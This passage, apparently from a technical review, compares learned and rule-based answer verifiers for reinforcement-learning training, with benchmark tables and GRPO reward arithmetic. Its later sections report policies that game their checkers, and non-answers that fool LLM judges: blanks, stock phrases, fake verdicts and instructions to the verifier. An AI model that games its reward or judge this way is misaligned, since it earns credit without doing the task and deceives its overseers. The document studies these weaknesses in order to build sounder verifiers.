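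Differences in labelling rules probably add to xVerify's errors. Chen and colleagues told their annotators to ignore a cut-off final check if the response had already given a clear answer. Liu and colleagues label a response "invalid" if it is clearly cut off and incomplete, and count it as incorrect in their main results. xVerify could lose points on such a response by following the rule it learned. But only 7% of the items are invalid for any reason, so this can't explain most of the gap.

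How the scores are averaged makes a smaller difference. Liu and colleagues give each of the four subject areas equal weight, which reduces the influence of mathematics, xVerify's weakest area. Weighting every item equally instead lowers xVerify's accuracy from 80.8% to about 78.7%. Zheng and colleagues got 78.0% when they ran xVerify themselves.

Each team's verifier also has an advantage on its own benchmark, since the training and test data follow the same conventions. CompassVerifier-7B leads xVerify-8B by 6.7 points on its own benchmark, VerifierBench. On benchmarks from other teams, which allow a fairer comparison, it leads by only 2.8 points on VerifyBench-Hard and 1.1 on SCI-VerifyBench, and xVerify leads by 0.2 on the ordinary part of the May 2025 VerifyBench. CompassVerifier is probably better at verifying difficult answers, but by a smaller margin than on VerifierBench.

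### Reasoning and prompts

When Liu and colleagues tested models on VerifierBench, they required each one to give its verdict without reasoning first. This makes the comparison fair on compute, but it disadvantages general-purpose models, which weren't trained to judge answers in one step. Zheng and colleagues later reran VerifierBench and let the general-purpose models reason first. Qwen2.5-72B's score rose from 66.6% to 82.6%, and Qwen3-8B's from 59.1% to 85.6%.

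The prompts also differed, so reasoning may not account for the whole 26-point gain. Still, with reasoning, Qwen3-8B matched CompassVerifier-7B, which scored 85.6% in the same run, and a thinking version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters did slightly better than CompassVerifier-32B. The specialised verifiers use less computation, since CompassVerifier wrote one token per verdict and Qwen3-8B wrote about 1,860.

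The effect of prompts is easiest to see on VerifyBench-Hard, because three teams ran many of the same models on its 1,000 items. The first column of scores comes from the benchmark's own paper, which used one prompt for all general models and each specialised verifier's own prompt. Liu and colleagues used their own prompt for both general models and CompassVerifier. Zheng and colleagues first gave general models a prompt that allowed reasoning and CompassVerifier its default prompt, then tried a version of xVerify's prompt that also allowed reasoning.

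| Model | VerifyBench | Liu and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues, xVerify's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.4 | 78.5 | 85.2 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.7 | 81.8 | – | – |
| Qwen3-235B | 70.6 | – | 86.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 84.3 | – | 85.9 | 79.5 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 85.9 | 88.1 | 87.5 | 80.3 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 87.9 | 89.7 | 88.3 | 84.7 |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | – | – | 90.3 | 89.7 |

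Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy ranges from 62.4% to 85.2%, depending on who ran the test. This range is wider than the gap between most of the models in the table. A published score for a general-purpose judge therefore applies only to the combination of model, prompt and output limit that was tested.

Specialised training reduces sensitivity to the prompt but doesn't remove it. CompassVerifier stayed above 86% with the benchmark's own prompt in Liu and colleagues' test. But CompassVerifier-7B lost 7.2 points with the other prompt in Zheng and colleagues' test, while SCI-Verifier-8B lost only 0.6. Each team chose the alternative prompt for its test and found its own verifier to be robust.

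A prompt that raises a verifier's score on one benchmark can lower it on another. xVerify's prompt lowered the score of gpt-oss-20b by 6.4 points on VerifyBench-Hard but raised it by 7.8 points on SCI-VerifyBench. Someone choosing a verifier should test it on a few hundred answers from their own model, with the exact prompt they intend to use.

Two of these papers seem to calculate F1 differently. Liu and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both report an accuracy of 83.2% for xVerify-8B on VerifyBench-Hard, but Liu and colleagues report an F1 of 70.7% and Zheng and colleagues 79.6%. The lower figure fits the standard formula, which treats "correct" as the class to find. Averaging that F1 with the F1 for the "incorrect" class gives about 79.5%, which is probably what Zheng and colleagues report. This average is usually higher than the standard F1 when most responses are wrong.

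### Cases that people find hard to label

To get reliable labels, the benchmark builders removed many of the cases that cause disagreements about grading. VerifierBench leaves out numerical answers without a clear tolerance, which excludes disputes like the one over 85.71 and 600/7. Zheng and colleagues excluded items on which their experts disagreed, and Aggarwal and colleagues dropped the 32 of their 200 answers (16%) that lacked two matching labels.

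These choices make sense for a benchmark, since a verifier shouldn't be marked wrong on a question that experts can't settle. But a verifier used in training still has to give a reward for every such answer. Two verifiers could have the same score on VerifierBench and treat rounded answers in opposite ways, and policies trained with them would learn to round differently.

Agreement between human graders is a more realistic standard than perfect accuracy. Chandak and colleagues removed the multiple-choice options from questions in MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and had models write their own answers. In July 2025, they published human grades for those answers and compared several automatic grading methods with the human grades. In one method, which they call "answer matching", a language model grades each answer using the reference answer.

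Their measure of agreement was Scott's π. If p is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

π = (p − c) / (1 − c)

The correction for chance matters because two graders who each accept 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time, although their π would be 0.

Even small recent models reached near-human agreement when matching answers to a reference, while judges without a reference answer and multiple-choice scoring both did much worse. On MATH, where Math-Verify supplied the ground truth, multiple-choice scoring had a π of only 0.26, and 85% of its errors were false positives. Several models' rankings also changed with the scoring method.

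This result is much more favorable to learned verifiers than the scores on VerifierBench or SCI-VerifyBench, mainly because Chandak and colleagues graded models' answers without selecting the ones that other judges disagreed on. They did filter the questions so that each had an answer specific enough to match. Their result supports using a small model to score benchmarks with clear references, where nearly all cases are routine. It doesn't show that the same model can handle the rejected answers that a hybrid verifier sends it, which are much more like the disputed ones.

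### Accuracy and use as a reward

*VerifyBench* (May 2025) tested whether a verifier's benchmark score predicts its usefulness in reinforcement learning. It trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on mathematics with five verifiers. The two with high benchmark scores, gpt-oss-20b at 94.8% and Qwen3-4B at 92.0%, improved the policy substantially, while some weaker verifiers made it worse.

That supports using a benchmark to rule out bad verifiers. It is much weaker evidence for choosing between good ones, because the other three verifiers scored between 61% and 81%. None of the five was a language model trained specifically for verification, so the experiment can't show whether a 2-point lead for xVerify or CompassVerifier would affect a policy.

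Accuracy also combines two errors that have different effects in training. On the July 2025 *VerifyBench*, xVerify-8B scored 90.0% and Qwen3-14B scored 91.1%, but xVerify rejected 14.5% of the correct responses and Qwen3-14B only 6.3%. By the same calculation as for the general-verifier, xVerify accepted about 7% of the wrong responses and Qwen3-14B about 11%. The better choice depends on how many of the policy's answers are wrong and what kinds of mistakes it makes, and both change as the policy learns.

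A benchmark tests a verifier on a fixed set of responses, written beforehand by other models that were usually trying to answer the question and gained nothing by fooling the verifier. If a verifier accepts one type of meaningless answer, that answer may not appear among several thousand benchmark items, so the verifier could still have a perfect score. A policy trained with that verifier needs to produce the answer only a few times by chance, because each acceptance earns a reward and makes the same answer more likely in the next batch. The May 2025 paper lists reward hacking among the problems that its benchmark cannot identify.

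## What recovered answers change in reinforcement learning

A false negative on a benchmark loses the model credit for one answer, but in training it also changes how the algorithm treats the other answers to the same question. Most of the experiments here use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group, so rejecting a correct answer affects the scores of the rest.

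### One group of eight answers

For each question, the policy writes n answers, and the checker gives answer i a reward r_i of 1 or 0. GRPO converts each reward into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_n)) / √(var(r_1, …, r_n) + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, and the effect is stronger when the advantage is further from zero.

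If a checker rejects all six wrong answers in a group of eight, the advantages depend on whether it accepts each of the two correct ones.

| Verdicts on the two correct answers | Accepted correct answer | Rejected correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rejected | – | 0 | 0 |
| One accepted, one rejected | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Both accepted | +1.73 | – | −0.58 |

If the checker rejects both correct answers in a group of eight, all eight rewards are 0, every advantage is 0, and the policy learns nothing from the question. If it rejects only one, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The rejected answer has an advantage of −0.125 / 0.33, or about −0.38, so training makes it less likely although it is correct. Training also reinforces the accepted answer more than it would if the checker had accepted both, so the policy shifts towards wording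 that the rules accept.

The penalty is much larger when the policy has nearly mastered a question. If all eight answers are correct and the checker rejects one, that answer gets −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each. A perfect checker would have given all eight the same reward, so the group would not have changed the policy. The faulty checker instead trains the policy only on how it writes its answers.

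Whole groups disappear more often if the checker's mistakes fall on the same questions. With a false-negative rate of 10% and independent mistakes, the checker would reject both answers in 1% of groups with two correct answers. But Gupta and Joshi cite a measured correlation of 0.53 between failures within groups of eight rollouts. At that correlation, the chance of losing both is 0.1² + 0.53 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 6%. Some of the correlation may only reflect the difficulty of the questions.

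### False negatives during a training run

Xu and colleagues measured this in two GRPO runs, one training Qwen2.5-7B and the other Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Each run made 12 passes over 5,000 hard Big-Math questions, sampling eight answers per question on each pass, and Prime Verifier assigned the rewards. The two language models that had labelled TinyV's training data then regraded the answers.

On average, about 20% of the rollouts were correct answers that Prime Verifier had rejected. Early in training, Prime Verifier rejected every rollout for half of the questions in a batch, but after regrading, only 35% of the questions had no correct rollout. In a batch of 128, about 19 questions therefore had a correct rollout but gave the policy nothing to learn from. The difference shrank later in the run.

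These figures are probably higher than they would be on ordinary mathematics questions. If 20% of all rollouts are false negatives, the false-negative rate must be at least 20%, about twice the estimate for Big-Math as a whole. The researchers selected questions on which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a recorded pass rate of 25%, so the rules had accepted one of its four answers. Such a question may be difficult, or its reference answer may be one the rules can't match, so this selection favours false negatives.

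By the end of the runs, 46.7% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 50.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced at least one false negative. One is not many, since each question received 96 rollouts, but the errors were concentrated. About half of the questions had none, so given the 20% average, roughly 40% of all rollouts on the other questions were correct answers that earned no reward.

### A theorem about slower learning

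Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that false negatives slow learning. They measure the progress made at step k by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies:

D_k = KL(π_{k−1} ‖ π_k)

This number is 0 if the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. The theorem states that D_k is larger at every step for a policy trained on true rewards than for one trained on rewards with false negatives.

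Let P_k be the success rate of the policy trained on true rewards, and let Q_k be the success rate of the policy trained with a faulty checker, as measured by that checker. The proof assumes that P_k rises at every step but never doubles in one step. It also uses P_k > Q_k for every k, which the paper presents as a consequence of the definition of a false negative.

Under an idealised model of GRPO, the divergence D(a, b) depends on the current success rate a and the previous success rate b. The proof starts from D(P_k, P_{k−1}) and lowers both success rates together by Δ_k = P_k − Q_k. According to the proof, D falls along the way and ends at D(Q_k, Q_{k−1}), the divergence for the policy trained with false negatives.

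But the path ends at D(Q_k, P_{k−1} − Δ_k), which is the required value only if the gap between the two policies' success rates was the same at the previous step. The theorem doesn't assume this. For example, suppose the first policy improves from 40% to 44% and the second from 30% to 32%. The gap is now 12 points, and subtracting it from the first policy's earlier rate gives 28%, but the second policy's earlier rate was 30%. If the gap stayed the same, both success rates would rise by equal amounts at every step, so the proof would cover only cases in which false negatives don't slow that rise.

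The proof has other gaps. It requires the current rate to be less than twice the previous one along the whole path, but the assumption covers only the starting point. It uses the same function D for both policies, although D contains the starting model's success rate, which is lower when the checker rejects correct answers. A later step drops two second-derivative terms that are both negative when the success rate is above 75%, so its conclusion doesn't follow.

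The claim is also doubtful as a description of training. A policy that learns quickly has less left to learn, so the slower policy should eventually change more per step. The divergence also measures how far a policy moves, whether or not it moves towards correct answers. For example, when a checker rejects one of eight correct answers, it causes a change that true rewards would not have. The group arithmetic shows how false negatives can waste training data, but experiments are needed to measure the size of the effect.

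### Benchmark results with TinyV

In their main comparison, Xu and colleagues trained both policies on 5,000 Big-Math questions that had produced false negatives. One run used Prime Verifier alone, and another added TinyV. A third run used Prime Verifier on 5,000 questions from DeepScaleR, whose answers are easy to check. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Policy and training | HardVerify-Math | MATH500 | AMC | OlympiadBench | Average |
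|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Big-Math, Prime Verifier | 58.6 | 72.4 | 44.6 | 31.7 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Big-Math, TinyV added | 68.7 | 73.4 | 43.4 | 32.4 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DeepScaleR, Prime Verifier | 53.0 | 72.6 | 38.6 | 32.5 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Big-Math, Prime Verifier | 62.7 | 79.8 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Big-Math, TinyV added | 69.1 | 80.8 | 53.0 | 37.0 | 60.0 |
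| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepScaleR, Prime Verifier | 55.8 | 78.0 | 56.6 | 36.1 | 56.6 |

Most of TinyV's advantage comes from HardVerify-Math, whose answers are hard to verify. Without it, TinyV's average gain over Prime Verifier is 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. TinyV does worse in two of the other comparisons, by 1.2 points on AMC and 1.0 on OlympiadBench. The AMC scores are consistent with a test of 83 questions, which would make that loss a single question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained four questions on the same test.

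The 10-point gain on HardVerify-Math is unlikely to be due to chance, while the 6.4-point gain for the other policy is less certain. With about 250 questions, the standard error of the difference is a little over 4 points if the two scores are treated as independent. This estimate doesn't include variation between training runs, and the paper appears to report only one run per setting.

The choice of training questions mattered about as much as the verifier. With Prime Verifier, switching from DeepScaleR to the hard-to-verify questions raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on HardVerify-Math by 6.8 points, and adding TinyV raised it by another 6.4. However, the model got its best AMC score when trained on DeepScaleR.

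Grading may have inflated TinyV's results on HardVerify-Math and lowered them on the other three benchmarks. A language model graded HardVerify-Math, and it may share conventions with the models that labelled TinyV's training data. If both accept 85.71 for 600/7, a policy that learned to round from TinyV would also get credit for rounding on the test. Prime Verifier graded the other three benchmarks. During training, the policy could be rewarded for answers Prime Verifier rejected, as long as TinyV accepted them. Prime Verifier may therefore have rejected some of the TinyV policies' correct answers on these benchmarks, in which case the small gains there are underestimates.

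All these results come from training data on which Prime Verifier fails unusually often. They show that a learned verifier can help a policy learn from such data, but the gain on an ordinary mathematics dataset would probably be smaller.

### Results from other training runs

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on three datasets, without selecting questions for false negatives, using either Math-Verify alone or a hybrid verifier. For DeepScaleR, the hybrid in the table uses DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was not specially trained as a verifier. For the other two datasets, it uses general-verifier. The recall figures are for Math-Verify on answers from a stronger model.

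| Training data | Math-Verify's recall | Test | Before training | Math-Verify | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 0.94 | Average of six maths benchmarks | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.88 | Average of six maths benchmarks | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 0.47 | GPQA-Diamond | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 |

The hybrids did better each time, by 2.3, 1.9 and 3.6 points. Math-Verify rejects about 6% of correct answers on DeepScaleR and 53% on WebInstruct-Verified, so the hybrids had roughly nine times as many errors to repair on the second dataset, but their gain there was less than twice as large. The tests differ, so this comparison is rough. Even when trained with a checker that rejects more than half of the correct answers, the policy gained 5 points on GPQA-Diamond.

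On DeepScaleR, the largest gain was on AIME, where accuracy rose from 15.3% to 20.4%. AIME answers are whole numbers, which rules grade well, so this gain can't come from a grader that accepts more formats. It suggests that recovered answers can make the policy better at mathematics, although AIME is so small that 5 points is only one or two questions. The Skywork-OR1 average also obscures a drop from 38.6% to 35.3% on Minerva Math, a set of science and mathematics problems.

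A more accurate verifier didn't produce a better policy on DeepScaleR. The general-verifier recovers about 80% of the correct answers that Math-Verify rejects on this dataset, while the untrained model recovers about half, but the average was 57.0 with the general-verifier in the hybrid and 57.3 with the untrained model. The mathematics scores come from each run's best checkpoint, which tends to inflate every run's score slightly. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is about seven of the 198 questions.

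Liu and colleagues found a much larger difference when they used CompassVerifier as the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the Open-S1 dataset with several reward sources and tested each policy 32 times on every question. The last column gives each verifier's accuracy on VerifierBench without reasoning.

| Source of reward | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | Accuracy on VerifierBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
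| None (before training) | 2.7 | 1.8 | 34.1 | – |
| Math-Verify | 8.9 | 7.2 | 63.1 | – |
| Tencent's Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR | 17.4 | 16.2 | 80.5 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19.8 | 16.6 | 81.2 | 73.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.6 | 15.4 | 81.6 | 63.8 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 21.2 | 17.3 | 82.2 | 87.5 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 21.2 | 17.2 | 83.3 | 90.8 |

CompassVerifier-7B beat Math-Verify by 12.3 points on AIME 2024 and 19.1 on MATH500. Every other language model also beat Math-Verify by a wide margin, including Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 63.8% on VerifierBench. That benchmark is unusually hard for Qwen2.5-32B because the model was used to help select the examples. Even so, the 27-point gap in verifier accuracy between Qwen2.5-32B and CompassVerifier-32B corresponds to less than 2 points on both AIME 2024 and MATH500.

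The Math-Verify run is unusual because ordinary false negatives in mathematics are too rare to explain a gap of this size. Huang and colleagues' policy also reached 80.0% on MATH500 with the same checker, though it was a larger model trained on different questions. A likely cause is that Math-Verify failed to extract answers. If an untrained policy often leaves its final answer unmarked, Math-Verify may have nothing to compare, while a language model that reads the whole response can still find the answer. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points as a reward in another team's run, so the benefit depends heavily on the setup.

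A learned verifier also changes which questions a developer can use. Aggarwal and colleagues built the Principia Collection, a training set of 248,748 graduate-level problems whose answers are mathematical objects like matrices and piecewise functions. Rule-based checkers often fail on these answers. In one example, SymPy couldn't match two infinite products that differed only in whether the index was called n or m.

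The four policies the team trained on this collection improved by 7 to 18 points on the team's own benchmark. They also gained 7.5 to 17.5 points on AIME 2024 and 12 to 25 on GPQA-Diamond, although the training answers were neither plain numbers nor multiple-choice options. When the team varied the verifier and the type of training data, it got the best results by using the large open model gpt-oss-120b as the verifier and leaving out multiple-choice questions.

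The gains are relative to the models before training, so they combine the effects of the new problems, the training and the verifier. The same gpt-oss-120b also wrote the problems and supplied the reference answers, by a majority vote over eight attempts. A mistake it makes consistently can therefore become the reference answer and pass the check. The result supports using learned verifiers to train on complicated answers, but it doesn't measure how much recovering answers helps on a fixed set of questions.

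### Qwen policies and familiar benchmarks

Nearly all this evidence comes from small Qwen models. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey used one. The policies used to compare rules with learned verifiers have 4 or 7 billion parameters and date from 2024 and 2025, so they are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. A stronger policy would probably lose more correct answers to the rules, because the rules' recall is lower on answers from stronger models, but it might also be better at finding a learned verifier's mistakes.

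Results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B are particularly hard to draw conclusions from. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models, or made them worse. One proposed explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test problems, since it could complete 54.6% of them from the first 60% of their text.

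If a random reward can produce most of the gain, MATH-500 is a poor way to compare verifiers for this model. The 1-point difference between TinyV and Prime Verifier there is little evidence that either is better. HardVerify-Math is an imperfect alternative because its questions come from MATH, OlympiadBench and Big-Math.

### How much random error training tolerates

On DeepScaleR, training with rules alone gained 14.0 points over the untrained policy, compared with 16.3 for the hybrid. Research on deliberately corrupted rewards helps explain why an imperfect checker can do so well.

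Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs. The clean reward was the share of three tests that a program passed. In the main experiment, they swapped passes and failures in all the test results for a randomly chosen fraction of groups.

With up to 20% of groups inverted, the average score late in training stayed within 1 percentage point of the 89.0% reached without errors. At 30%, the score was 2.0 points lower, and at 40% and above it fell substantially. The estimates are imprecise; at 20%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

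GRPO's formula explains much of this tolerance. Inverting a group changes the sign of every advantage, so +1.73 becomes −1.73. If p is the chance of inversion, the average advantage is (1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A. At p = 0.2, the average advantage keeps its original sign and 60% of its size.

The same error rate did more harm when the errors affected individual answers than when they affected whole groups. Without errors, the best score was 90.0%. With a 10% error rate, inverting whole groups gave a best score of 89.1%, inverting the results of single programs gave 86.4%, and inverting single test results gave 85.4%. Plesner and colleagues ran the last two settings only twice each. Errors within a group can change which answers rank highest, and the normalisation then spreads the effect to the other answers.

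A rule-based checker's mistakes follow neither pattern. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a question came up, while a checker that can't parse a reference answer will reject every correct answer to that question on every pass. Xu and colleagues' figures suggest that many false negatives are of this kind. The policy learns nothing from such a question but can still learn from the others, much as if the training set were smaller. This would explain why rules work fairly well overall, and why TinyV's largest gain was on questions like those the rules had effectively removed.

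Other false negatives depend on the format of the answer, and a policy can learn to avoid them. Gupta and Joshi describe one policy that switched to Chinese when its checker rejected answers in English, and others that learned to add `\boxed{}` so that Math-Verify would accept their answers. Adding a box is easy to learn, but some adjustments are harder. The survey reports an experiment by Cai and colleagues in which a policy scored 20.4 with format-dependent false negatives and 31.2 when the algorithm corrected for them.

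### False positives and false negatives

A hybrid verifier removes false negatives but adds some false positives, so its value in training depends on the relative cost of the two. For random errors, Gupta and Joshi give a simple rule. If the false-positive rate is F and the false-negative rate is N, a wrong answer earns F on average and a correct answer earns 1 − N. The difference, which is what GRPO can learn from, is

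J = 1 − F − N

An extra percentage point of false positives or false negatives lowers J by the same amount. On Skywork-OR1, adding the general-verifier to Math-Verify raises J from about 0.86 to 0.94, so the useful signal would increase by about a tenth despite the extra false positives.

Experiments suggest that false positives do somewhat more harm than the formula implies. Gupta and Joshi report that Rad and colleagues trained code-writing policies with random verifier errors at J = 0.3. The policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. The difference between the two error types is small next to the loss in either case.

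Gupta and Joshi also cite Plesner and colleagues for the advice to put precision first, but Plesner and colleagues say in the current version of their paper that their experiments can't show whether false negatives or false positives are worse. If a group has only the false-negative error, every answer in it appears wrong, and if it has only the false-positive error, every answer appears correct. All the advantages are 0 in both cases. If the group has both errors, correct answers appear wrong and wrong answers appear correct. Swapping the two error rates therefore doesn't change the training signal, apart from a penalty for missing code blocks.

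Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge gave a best score of 87.1%, compared with 70.4% for a 4-billion-parameter judge and 90.0% for the real tests. Both judges recognised more than 90% of passing results, but the smaller one had lower precision. This fits the view that false positives are more harmful than false negatives. However, each judge graded a different policy, and precision also falls when a policy produces fewer correct programs, so the difference in precision may not come from the judges alone.

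The formula for J applies only if the policy can't influence the verifier's errors. Reward hacking breaks that condition. It is possible only when the verifier produces false positives, meaning it accepts wrong answers, as it did in the runs by Huang and colleagues that collapsed.

### Training without a verifier

VeriFree, one of the methods in Gupta and Joshi's survey, avoids verdicts altogether. The policy writes its reasoning z for a question x, and the training program then calculates how likely the policy is to continue with the reference answer y*. That probability is the reward:

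r(z) = π(y* | x, z)

VeriFree's reward is the probability that the policy assigns to the reference answer after its reasoning. This equals the average reward the policy would get if it wrote a final answer after the same reasoning and an exact-match checker gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. VeriFree has no separate verifier for the policy to fool.

It also has the same weakness as exact matching. For example, after correct reasoning about the angle in a square, the policy might write 45° with probability 0.70 and π/4 with probability 0.25. If the reference is π/4, the reasoning receives a reward of only 0.25. Gupta and Joshi describe this as exchanging the false positives of learned verifiers for the false negatives of exact matching. Adding equivalent reference answers helped only slightly.

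A low reward for a correct attempt may still give a useful training signal when GRPO compares it with the other rewards in its group. If two correct attempts out of eight receive 0.25 and the six wrong ones receive almost nothing, each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73, the same as with rewards of 1 and 0. The method loses this signal when the policy almost never uses the reference's wording, or when correct attempts differ widely in how likely they make that wording.

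RLPR, a related method, averages the probabilities of the reference answer's individual tokens, so one unlikely token lowers the reward less. On questions from general subjects, its reward ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule-based checker and 69% for a learned verifier. Researchers still need a checker to score the trained policies. According to Gupta and Joshi, the same method has received different scores in papers that used different graders.

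## The wrong answers that learned verifiers accept

Learned verifiers produce two kinds of false positive. The first is an error of judgment, where the verifier overlooks a flaw in a real attempt at the question, such as a response that answers only two of three parts. The second is the acceptance of a non-answer, such as a blank, a lone symbol or meaningless text. Non-answers are more dangerous in training because a policy can produce them without attempting the question.

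### Errors of judgment

Liu and colleagues compiled the most detailed list of these errors while building VerifierBench. Seventeen of the error patterns they list describe responses that a verifier should mark incorrect. The table gives about half of these seventeen.

| What is wrong | Examples |
|---|---|
| Parts are missing | The response has fewer answers than the question has parts, or gives one solution when the question asks for all of them |
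| The response breaks an instruction | It leaves a formula unsimplified, or uses a number twice in a puzzle that allows each number once |
| The answer is nearly right | An interval includes an endpoint that it should exclude, or a long sequence has one item out of place |
| There is no settled answer | The response gives a program but not its result, or withdraws a correct answer after second thoughts |

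Liu and colleagues don't publish false-positive rates, but the accuracy and F1 for each answer type narrow them down. All the verifiers judged the same responses, so the number of correct responses must be consistent with every verifier's scores. For answers with several parts, this leaves between 74 and 92 correct responses out of 281. For sequences, it leaves between 48 and 70 out of 468. The share of wrong responses that each verifier accepted then falls within these ranges:

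| Verifier, no reasoning | Answers with several parts | Sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60–64% | 50–52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–25% | 2–7% |
| xVerify-8B | 13–20% | 0–5% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 7–15% | 6–11% |

Qwen3-8B accepted at least half of the wrong answers of both types when it had to give its verdict immediately. xVerify mostly errs by rejecting correct answers, but it accepted at least one in eight wrong answers with several parts. One matching part may make the whole answer look right. These rates are for responses that earlier judges had disagreed about, so they would be lower on ordinary mistakes.

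Some entries in the catalogue depend on a grading convention. Suppose the reference is 0.67 and the response is 0.6649. Under one pattern, a verifier should reject a response that gives more decimal places but rounds to a different value, and 0.6649 rounds to 0.66. But one of Liu and colleagues' own verification prompts allows a 1% tolerance for floating-point differences, which would let 0.6649 pass. Zhao and colleagues, who built AutoVerifier, treat unstated assumptions like these as biases that a verifier has to learn. A verifier that learned another team's convention will seem to make errors even when it applies its own rule correctly.

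### Blank and meaningless answers

Huang and colleagues tested how often verifiers accept answers that contain no solution. They prepared 13 kinds of these non-answers, including lone symbols, random characters, claims that the answer is correct, imitations of a verdict and instructions to the verifier. For each of 471 problems from DeepScaleR, every verifier judged one randomly chosen example of each kind, a total of 6,123 non-answers per verifier. The table gives the percentage accepted for four of the kinds and the average for all 13.

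| Verifier | Lone symbols | Random text | Claim of authority | Claim with an explanation | All 13 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-0.5B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| general-verifier | 5.9 | 18.1 | 22.1 | 28.5 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23.6 | 20.8 | 21.7 | 25.5 | 12.3 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 29.5 | 10.6 | 35.0 | 27.6 | 18.8 |
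| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.7 | 9.8 | 30.2 | 61.6 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 18.9 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 37.8 | 12.0 |

In the worst case, an xVerify model accepted non-answers on 1.1% of the problems (five of 471), and the general-verifier accepted them on 28.5%. Larger models usually did better, but Qwen2.5-Math-72B accepted ten times as many non-answers as Qwen2.5-72B, so size alone does not reliably prevent these errors.

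R1-Distill-Verifier, a fine-tuned version of the DeepSeek model in the row above it, accepted 11 of the 13 kinds of wrong answers more often than the original did. The largest increase, from 1.7% to 32.5%, was for answers that imitate a system message. The fine-tuned model accepted random text half as often as the original, but a policy later exploited it with random text.

The fine-tuning may not be the only cause of the increase. Huang and colleagues' prompt for untrained models leaves out the question and includes an instruction to reject nonsensical answers, such as random strings. Their prompt for trained verifiers doesn't include that instruction. If they used these prompts in the probing study, the two models differed in their instructions as well as their training.

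Zhao, Liu and colleagues (July 2025) ran a larger test in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trying each of ten even shorter non-answers on 18,252 questions from five test sets. Four consisted of a blank or a punctuation mark, and the other six were stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one.

The general-verifier accepted a blank answer to 66.8% of the 5,000 MATH questions, 53.4% of the grade-school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, and 50.5% of the AIME problems. But it accepted a full stop for only 1.3% of the MATH questions. It accepted one of the stock phrases for 87.0% of the AIME problems, but almost never accepted most of the others.

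A verifier can therefore have a low average rate of accepting wrong answers and still accept one particular string nearly every time, and a policy in training needs to find only one such string. Huang and colleagues' 5.9% for lone symbols is an average over several symbols, so the rate for one of them could be much higher.

Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of the non-answers in Huang and colleagues' study but about two thirds of those in the later study by Zhao, Liu and colleagues. Different prompts probably explain much of the gap. Zhao, Liu and colleagues gave the model the question and required an immediate yes or no, while Huang and colleagues left out the question, warned the model about nonsense and let it reason first. When Zhao, Liu and colleagues removed the question from their prompt, the model's average acceptance rate for non-answers fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 87.6% to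 zero on GSM8K.

A standard accuracy benchmark would not have revealed the problem. When the prompt included the question, Qwen2.5-72B scored 94.3% on the ordinary part of the May 2025 VerifyBench, slightly above GPT-4o.

### How a policy exploited a verifier

Huang and colleagues built R1-Distill-Verifier by fine-tuning the small DeepSeek model on roughly 20,000 of its own judgments. They collected answers to 1,000 DeepScaleR questions from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, had GPT-4o label them, and had the small model judge each answer eight times. They kept the judgments that agreed with GPT-4o and removed duplicates. Before they used the fine-tuned model in training, it looked better than the original, with higher recall and precision on answers that Math-Verify had rejected.

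All the answers in this training set were a capable model's attempts to solve the problem. The verifier was therefore probably trained on few non-answers, if any, and the ordinary accuracy test had the same gap.

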